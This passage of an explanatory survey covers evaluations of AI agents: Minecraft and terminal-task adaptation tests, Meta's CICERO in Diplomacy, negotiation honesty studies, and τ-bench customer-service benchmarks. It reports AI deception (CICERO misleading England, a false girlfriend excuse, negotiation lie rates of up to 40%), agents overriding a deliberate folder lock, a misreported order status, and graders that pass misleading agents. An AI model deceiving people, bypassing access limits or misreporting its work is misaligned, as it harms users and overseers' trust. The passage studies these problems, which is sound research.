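DeepMind has not replaced SIMA 2, and Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still presented it in August 2026 as the company's general game-playing agent. They also announced research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy, where agents would need to remember and plan over weeks or longer. The worlds available for practice have improved faster than the agent. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, introduced a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion.

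Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) took a different approach in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They put four agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The researchers could pause or stop the run at any time but never needed to.

These agents controlled their players by writing code, through an existing library for Minecraft bots. SIMA 2 had to find everything on the screen and press the right keys in time. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The Minecraft run also didn't need a reward model to tell whether the dragon was dead. It is strong evidence that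 agents can keep to a long plan and recover from failures, but not that they can handle an unfamiliar game with only a screen and a keyboard.

### When a working strategy stops working

A new game tests whether an agent can find a strategy, but an agent also has to notice when a strategy stops working. In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this second ability in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using *terminal agents*, which work by typing commands to a computer.

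The AGNI system starts from an ordinary task that GPT-5.5 has solved. A model examines the solution for assumptions that aren't in the instructions, such as that the agent can save files in a certain folder. AGNI then changes the computer so that one assumption fails, for example by making the folder read-only, but leaves the instructions and the grading program as they were. It keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 can solve it at least once without being told about the change. This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for testing, drawn from three sets. Seven models attempted each task five times.

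On the first set, which has 140 pairs, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second set and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
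| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 5 points on the original tasks but trails it by about 12 on the changed ones. A test in a fixed environment would have ranked them in the wrong order for a user whose software changes often. GPT-5.5's scores are probably inflated, because AGNI kept only tasks it could solve. The other models encountered the changes in at least 90.7% of attempts, so the changes were not specific to GPT-5.5's way of working. The study does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

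In another version of the test, the instructions described the change but not what to do about it. Singh and colleagues calculated how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed),

where each P is a success rate. If an agent scores 90% on the original tasks, 60% on the changed ones and 81% when told, the recovery is 21/30, or 0.7. The real average was 0.717, so most of the loss came from having to discover and work out the change during the task. A user who knows that a folder has become read-only could save the agent much of that trouble by mentioning it.

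Noticing that something was wrong was usually easier than adapting to it. According to a judge model's labels for each step, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

Practice in unchanged environments did little to fix this. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. With the same number of training tasks, half of them changed versions of the other half, it reached 59.8% on original tasks and 29.5% on changed ones. Also training it to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised its success rate on changed tasks to 37.9%. This suggests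 that the task setter in a loop like SIMA 2's should vary the world as well as the task. SIMA 2's improvement in Genie 3 landscapes where it had not practised also suggests this, although only the reward model scored that improvement.

The grading programs in these tests check the outcome but mostly not how the agent reached it. In the read-only example, Singh and colleagues say the agent has adapted successfully if it restores its own permission to write to the folder and completes the task. On a real computer, someone may have locked that folder on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by breaking a restriction, and suggest future tests of whether agents respect access limits.

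## An agent that negotiates with people in Diplomacy (CICERO)

In the Playhouse and in SIMA 2's games, the agent only had to do what a person asked. A personal assistant also deals with third parties whose interests differ from its user's, such as the colleague who wants the deadline meeting on the evening of the school play. In 2022 Meta built CICERO, an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game that consists largely of dealing with such people. CICERO is old by 2026 standards, but its designers published how it chose both its moves and its words, so we can examine whether the two matched.

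### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, then everyone submits orders at the same time. When two equally strong units contest a region, usually neither moves. A player can break the tie by ordering a unit to support another player's, so players rarely make much progress without help from a rival. No agreement is binding, and an ally who supports an attack in spring may take the attacker's territory in autumn.

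Programs for chess and poker became strong by playing against copies of themselves. This works when one player's gain is the other's loss, but copies that need to cooperate can settle on habits that people don't share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier agent trained this way that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, even when nobody could talk. CICERO therefore had to predict what people would do.

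### From a plan to a message

CICERO's language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. Imitating those messages would have produced fluent talk unconnected to CICERO's own moves, so the team used a second model to label each message with an *intent*, meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. Some players had lied about their moves, so before training the second model, the team removed the 5% of turns judged most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

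During a game, a planner supplied an intent, which paired a move for CICERO with a move for the message's recipient, and the language model wrote a message to fit. If the plan was for England to support CICERO's army into Burgundy, CICERO asked England for that support. CICERO's move in the intent was the one it currently planned to make. For the recipient's move, it picked the one that was best for CICERO from those the recipient might plausibly make. CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when the turn ended.

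Two expert players, both members of the team, rated unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the board nor an intent.

### The planner's rule

Meta's *CICERO* (2022) illustrates why the planner couldn't simply imitate people. A player might thank CICERO for agreeing to move its unit out of Paris when it hadn't agreed to. In the training data, such messages nearly always follow a real agreement, so an imitator may leave Paris even if that is a blunder.

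The planner, called piKL, balances imitation against winning. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, given the board and the conversation, and let Q(a) be the move's value, measured as the expected share of the final score. The planner assumes that each player chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when π equals τ and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much that distance costs. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot help, so the derivative

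Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ

must be the same number, c, for every move. Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) multiplied by a constant that doesn't depend on the move, and so

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose that after the message about Paris, τ is 0.9 for leaving and 0.1 for staying, and that leaving is worth 0.20 of the final score and staying is worth 0.25. The odds of staying are then (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.05/λ).

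- With λ = 0.1, the exponential is 1.65, the odds are 0.18, and the probability of staying is 15%. The player mostly does what people usually do.
- With λ = 0.01, the exponential is 148, the odds are 16.5, and the probability of staying is 94%. The player mostly does what pays.

The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the planner repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested the rule in Diplomacy without messages. With λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and its score was 1.4 times as high.

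To predict other players, CICERO used a range of λ values, with basic limits of 0.001 and 0.3, which allowed for both loyal and ruthless opponents. For its own move, it chose the action a with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003. In the Paris example, the conversation adds only 0.003 × ln 9, or 0.0066, in favour of leaving, while staying is worth 0.05 more. The same small term held CICERO to promises it had actually made. Even if the imitation model had been 99% sure that CICERO would keep its word, CICERO would have broken it for a gain of 1.4 percentage points in expected score.

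### Filters on outgoing messages

The language model still made mistakes, so CICERO ran every message through filters before sending it. These filters are an early form of oversight of what an agent says to people, although no person took part. When a filter rejected a message, the language model wrote another, whereas the monitors described earlier flag work for a person to review. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes three main filters.

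| Filter | What it looked for | Result in tests | Use in live games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Errors typical of language models | Caught 83% of the nonsense among 362 messages labelled by experts | Blocked 53% of messages |
| Intent | Messages that made CICERO's planned move seem less likely | Caught 65% of the contradictions among 1,013 messages | Blocked 19% of messages |
| Value | Messages likely to cost CICERO points | Experts with a preference chose the accepted message over the blocked one 62% of the time | Set to apply about 15% of the time |

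The nonsense filter combined 16 classifiers, any of which could block a message. The team trained them to distinguish real messages from corrupted copies, in which, for example, "Paris" was changed to "Picardy" or a count of armies was off by one. The team worried that such a filter would favour bland replies like "ok", which are rarely wrong, and the median message did get 7% shorter.

The intent filter matters most for honesty, but its test included only 20 messages that contradicted the plan, out of 1,013. The filter caught 13 of them and missed seven. It also blocked 24% of the other messages, or roughly 240, so only about one in 19 blocked messages actually contradicted the plan. The team had set the filter's threshold on these same messages, so the filter may have done worse on new ones.

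For the value filter, CICERO drafted eight messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and dropped the worst three if the stakes were high enough. The filter was meant to stop CICERO from leaking its plans, for instance by telling a neighbour which territory it was about to attack, and did nothing to protect the recipient.

The remaining filters were simpler. Lists of insults caught three of about 1,300 unfiltered messages. Another list of roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", was meant to stop the language model from inventing a personal life, a behavior it had picked up from human chat. The list couldn't cover every case. When CICERO went offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

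All these filters examined messages. None of them compared CICERO's final orders with what it had promised earlier in the turn.

### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An even split between seven players would give each 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

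The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes pass for human ones and expected slower games to be harder.

The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI agents, but not that CICERO was in these games. The team wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and feared that people who knew would treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the games, the team informed everyone and asked for consent before publishing their conversations. One player had mentioned a suspicion after a game, but it didn't spread.

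### A lie or a changed plan

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of them, went further in a statement quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying the agent was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because all its messages matched its current plans, though those plans sometimes changed. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in a question-and-answer session under the account MetaAI_Official that CICERO "lied" only by accident.

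Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. They argued that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to keep it, and that CICERO had done neither.

The personal assistant illustrates the distinction. Suppose it tells the colleague that Thursday is free. The message is false if the calendar already shows a meeting, but if the meeting is added an hour later, the message was true when sent and the plan has changed. The colleague sees only the message and what happens on Thursday, and can't tell which case occurred without knowing the agent's plan when it wrote the message.

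Park and colleagues' main example of a lie comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it promised to defend England.

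The order of events is strong evidence of deception, but not proof. CICERO recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have switched to helping England and then back. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers this explanation but rejects it as an absurd way to think about deception. It also quotes CICERO's remark to Germany that England "thinks I'm supporting him". Even if CICERO's plan did change this way, that message described England's false belief to the player CICERO was telling to move into the North Sea.

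Some of the other examples are better explained by a change of plan. CICERO agreed with England to keep troops out of an area, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. The girlfriend excuse, however, was false when CICERO sent it, and it could not be compared with a plan because an intent contained only moves on the board. For this reason, and because the intent filter missed some contradictions, Lewis's statement that all the messages matched planned actions was too strong.

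The dispute is partly about how to define deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. By that definition, an agent that keeps changing its plans and lets its allies keep relying on the old ones can deceive them without sending a false message. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies CICERO as deceptive because of its effect on other players, while accepting that CICERO's designers aimed for honesty.

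The LessWrong essay compares two people who each agree to share a flat with a friend and then get a job in another town. One tells the friend at once, and the other says nothing for weeks. Both honestly changed their plans, but only the first treated the friend fairly. Nothing in CICERO's design required it to warn an ally, and the value filter would tend to block a warning that would lose it points. "Largely honest" reasonably describes how CICERO composed most of its messages, but the phrase would have misled an ally who took it to mean that CICERO would keep its promises.

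### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games to measure what the original study had not (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. The people knew they would face a program. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

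CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. But its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. A clearer sign of its strength is that, for each of the seven powers, it finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power.

A program looked for broken commitments by extracting the moves that players promised in their messages and comparing those moves with the players' final orders. It measured persuasion by counting how often a recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

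| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, CICERO broke commitments about half as often as people did. However, only 51% of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It also missed vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. Because it compared promises with final orders, it counted both lies and changes of plan as broken commitments. The figures make it hard to argue that CICERO was unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player, but they don't show whether CICERO meant what it told England.

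People nevertheless suspected CICERO more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since senders had admitted lying in only five of the 162 human messages marked as lies. People also lied to CICERO more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% for CICERO and 2.0% for people.

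This distrust may also explain some of CICERO's weakness at persuasion, because by the end of a game people could usually tell which players were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO won through tactics more than talk. In 180 games between copies of CICERO, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best form of communication added 0.2, an effect that could easily be chance. If CICERO's messages had little effect on its results, those results are also weak evidence for Goff's claim, in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that it played better when it didn't lie.

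A planner like CICERO's can also help the person receiving the messages. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) detects proposals in Diplomacy that look attractive but would leave the recipient worse off, by estimating how much each move is worth. The method misses many lies, but its warnings are usually right, which suits a tool that interrupts people. Its designers have not yet tested whether it helps players during a live game.

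### Negotiating without a planner

CICERO needed a separate planner because its language model was small and could not play well alone. By 2025, a separate planner was no longer necessary. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) described the board in text that ordinary language models could follow. A model with 24 billion parameters could then finish full games, including the messages, without special training, and larger models played better.

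These models have no separate plan that a filter can compare with each message, so the problem that Meta's team tried to solve returns. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) addresses this in simulated nuclear crises between models by having each model state an intended action before choosing a real one. The stated and chosen actions matched about 70% of the time overall, with rates of 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. A mismatch could still be either a lie or a changed plan, because the stated intention is also a message to the opponent.

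Bargaining over a price or a job makes some lies easier to identify. In *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues privately told each side what every possible deal was worth to it and what it would get by walking away. If a negotiator claims to have a better offer elsewhere and doesn't, the claim is false when made, whatever happens later. Business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5 in 89 sessions over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer. GPT-5 did at least as well as the students, even though those in the job exercise had extra training for that kind of negotiation.

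Models with good results were not always honest. Across the benchmark, in which models mostly bargained with each other, the assessed lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For xAI's models it ranged from single digits to roughly the low teens, which suggests that language models can negotiate without lying often.

Agents have also begun to negotiate over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a week-long marketplace at the company's San Francisco office. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, and no person had to approve an offer or a sale. Buyers and sellers could therefore get a deal without reading any of the messages that led to it.

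## Customer-service agents tested on simulated users (τ-bench)

CICERO's filters examined its messages but not whether its orders kept its promises. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, a program checks what the agent did to a company's records but checks little of what it told the customer. The test was introduced at Sierra, a company that builds such agents for businesses, and the Greek letter tau in its name is short for tool, agent and user. A language model plays the customer, which makes testing cheap, but an agent that can satisfy a simulated customer may not satisfy a real one.

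### The shop and its customer

The retail version imitates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, most of them for looking up or changing these records. Under its written policy, the agent must confirm the customer's identity, must get a clear yes before changing anything, and may exchange items from an order only once. The airline version's rules are more complicated. For example, the number of free bags depends on both membership tier and cabin class.

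A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, whom Yao and colleagues call the user. It follows an instruction that the agent can't see, which gives the customer a name, a goal, preferences and sometimes a mood (one customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief"). The agent helps the customer but also works for the shop, so it has to refuse requests that the policy forbids.

At the end of the conversation, a program computes the score

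r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the database exactly matches the one correct final state. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain any required information, such as a price, which the program looks for as a string of characters. A single correct state requires careful instructions, because a customer with no preferred payment method might choose a different one each time. The team ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those that it rarely or never solved.

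### Yusuf Rossi's keyboard

In one retail task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, whose order included a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. He wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and coloured backlighting, but if the shop has none, he will take one without a backlight. He also wants a thermostat that works with Google Home, and he wants to settle everything at once.

Yusuf gave his order number and asked about "a couple of exchanges". The agent, GPT-4o, asked for his email address. He preferred not to share it and gave his name and postcode, which the policy also allows. The agent found his account and asked what he wanted to exchange, and he started with the keyboard. After checking the stock, the agent told him the exact model was unavailable and offered two others. He chose the one with no backlight. The agent described the exchange, including a refund of $3.17, and submitted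 it once he agreed.

Then Yusuf brought up the thermostat. The agent found a suitable one for $249.01 and he agreed, but this time the tool returned an error. The first exchange had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", which prevented a second exchange. The agent transferred him to a human. The score was 0 because in the correct final state, one exchange covers both items.

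The policy stresses that the agent must collect all the items before it makes an exchange. Yusuf could not have known this, but he had mentioned a couple of exchanges, so the agent had reason to ask about the other one. The agent's note to the human colleague also wrongly stated that the order was still marked as delivered, but the scoring program ignores such notes.

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested, succeeding on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In 55% the agent gave wrong information or filled in a detail wrongly, in 25% it took the wrong kind of action, as with Yusuf, and in 19% it handled only part of the request. When they removed the policy, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so most of its retail successes probably came from common sense rather than the policy. On airline tasks, where common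 sense helps less, the score fell by 22.4 points.

### The same task, eight times

An average score doesn't tell a customer whether the agent will do the same thing next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

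where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts.

- For k = 1, the estimate is 6/8, or 0.75, which is the ordinary success rate.
- For k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them include no failure. The estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21.

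Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but estimates made this way are too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1, since any four of the eight attempts include a success. This measure suits someone who can generate four programs, test them and keep one that works. It doesn't suit customer service, because a customer can't have an order cancelled four times and keep the best result. If a personal assistant with this record moves the same weekly appointment for four weeks, the estimated chance that it makes no mistakes is 21%. The chance that it gets the first three weeks right is 20/56, or 36%, and by then the user may have stopped checking.

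GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks when given one attempt, but under 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 2% all eight times. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This is better for users than being unreliable at everything, provided they can tell which tasks it solves reliably.

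### When the customer has to act too

In the first τ-bench, the customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools. If a customer has no mobile data, the agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared world and each sees only part of it.

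The phone is simulated, and the customer's answers depend on its actual state. Each task combines several faults, and each fault comes with code that causes it, steps that fix it and a check that confirms the fix. A program built 2,285 tasks this way, and the team selected 114 for the benchmark.

GPT-4.1 scored 74% on retail and 56% on airline tasks but only 34% on telecom. To find out how much of this came from having to guide someone, the researchers had the agent work alone, with all the tools, including the phone's, and a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower, and o4-mini 25 points lower, when working through a customer than when working alone. Even alone, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52%, so the repairs were hard too.

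The simulated customer's personality also affected how well agents did. They generally did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and doesn't know terms like "VPN". When no personality was specified, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a simulated user with no description does not represent an average customer.

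### Scores in late 2026

The older tests are now easy for the best models. By May 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on its *Tau2 Telecom* page and 91.9% on its *Tau2 Retail* page.

Sierra released a third version on 18 March 2026. It corrected many of the older tasks and added banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, GPT-5.2 was the best model at launch but succeeded on only about 25% of the banking tasks. It reached 40% even when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the rules was not the main problem. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind.

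The third version also tests agents that talk on the phone, with background noise, bad connections and customers who interrupt. If the agent mishears one letter of a name, it may fail to identify the customer and be unable to continue. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
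|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, by May 2026) |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, by May 2026) |
| Banking | About 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |
| Voice | 30% (gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026) |

The two retail scores are not strictly comparable, because the tasks changed in between. Some changes were necessary because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a leaderboard for agents. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some invalid tasks remain after the revisions, and that the way the benchmark combines scores makes some models look better than they are.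 Because of these problems, a lead of a point or two on these tests is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest τ-bench benchmark, tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent. It gives the model a business's records, some existing code and access to a client who knows the requirements, then tests the finished agent on simulated customers that the model has not seen. The models told the client almost nothing and usually delivered the first design that ran.

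### Simulated customers and real ones

All these scores depend on the simulated customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with simulated users on ten dimensions and found consistent differences. Two studies from 2026 tested τ-bench with real people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o. They first ran the benchmark five times with simulated customers, then chose three tasks that had succeeded in none of the five runs, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to five. To measure how far simulated results were from human ones, they used

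gap = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human attempts at that level.

For Americans the gap was 15.1 percentage points. Tasks that had always failed with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that had succeeded in three runs out of five succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These errors partly cancel out in the average over all levels, which was 45.2% with people and 50% (by design) with simulated customers, so comparing averages would have missed most of the problem. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact, because a task can fail five times in a row by bad luck and there were only three tasks at each level.

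The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of tasks) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. The gap between simulated and human results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not have learned that the agent served some real customers worse.

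Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 original tasks, three per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

GPT-4o, one of the simulators, shows where the extra points may have come from.

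| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users often give their full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent never has to ask. A typical person might write only that they need help with a return "under Sarah". When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulators politely suggest trying something else. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate. The people were paid to play a part, and someone who had really lost money on a flight would probably be less patient.

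Simulated users also resemble each other more than real people do. Eight conversations with one simulator probably vary less than conversations with eight different customers, so an agent's consistency, as measured by pass^k, may be too high.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and neither did four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human. Agents scored below the human baseline when those four played the customer, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

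### Whether agents would rank the same

A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score would still be useful for choosing between agents, because their order wouldn't change. Neither study tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, and Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second agent to check the ranking of the simulators. The Playhouse team reported a rank correlation with live trials for its Standardised Test Suite, but neither of these studies includes one.

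Some agents would probably rank differently with real customers. Suppose one agent asks good questions and another guesses whatever it hasn't been told. Both may succeed equally often with a simulated customer who volunteers everything, but the guesser will fall behind with real people. The choice of simulator can also matter as much as the choice of agent. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, GPT-4o's retail score rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

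The arguments for simulated customers are mainly practical. In 2025 Barres and colleagues could run every task in all three domains once for about $40. A simulator, unlike a person, can also start the same conversation eight times with no memory of the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues add that real customers also misread things and agree to the wrong product, so an agent should cope with an imperfect simulator.

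Developers can also correct simulators. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a set, and found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones. In about one conversation in eight, the error made the task impossible. On telecom tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do and say, 16% of conversations contained errors, and 6% contained errors that made the task impossible. Making a simulator behave like a person is harder than making it follow instructions correctly. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some features improved but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

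One proposal is to use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems sensible, and Collaborative Gym, a platform for joint work between agents and people, also tests agents with both simulated and real users.

### The right records and the wrong message

A major strength of the database check is that an agent can't pass just by sounding reassuring. If it was supposed to freeze a card and didn't, it fails. However, an agent that misleads the customer can still pass as long as the records end up right.

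In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who is sad and in debt and wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy allows only the return or the exchange, and she will choose whichever saves her more money. To pass, the agent must return the bottle and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It could also falsely tell her that the offer expires in five minutes, or that the refund will arrive tomorrow, and still score 1. It could also return the bottle without asking her to confirm, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge would break the policy without affecting the score. When the policy requires a refusal, the correct final state may be an unchanged database, so an agent that refuses for an invented reason can also pass.

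Zhou and colleagues asked their human customers whether each task had succeeded, and the answers often disagreed with the program's verdict. People considered 70.6% of the "failed" conversations successful, and 33% of the "passed" ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty answer keys and tasks with other acceptable solutions may explain some of the disagreements, but customers can also be wrong, because they can't see the database. In another of the original tasks, the simulated customer asked for a less bright lamp and accepted the agent's recommendation without checking it. A person who did the same might report a success and discover the mistake when the lamp arrived.

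### Judge models in nine languages

Yao and colleagues suggested that a judge model could read the whole conversation and look for false statements or missing confirmations. A joint exercise examined, among other questions, how reliable such a judge would be. The participants were government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages, including French and Telugu.

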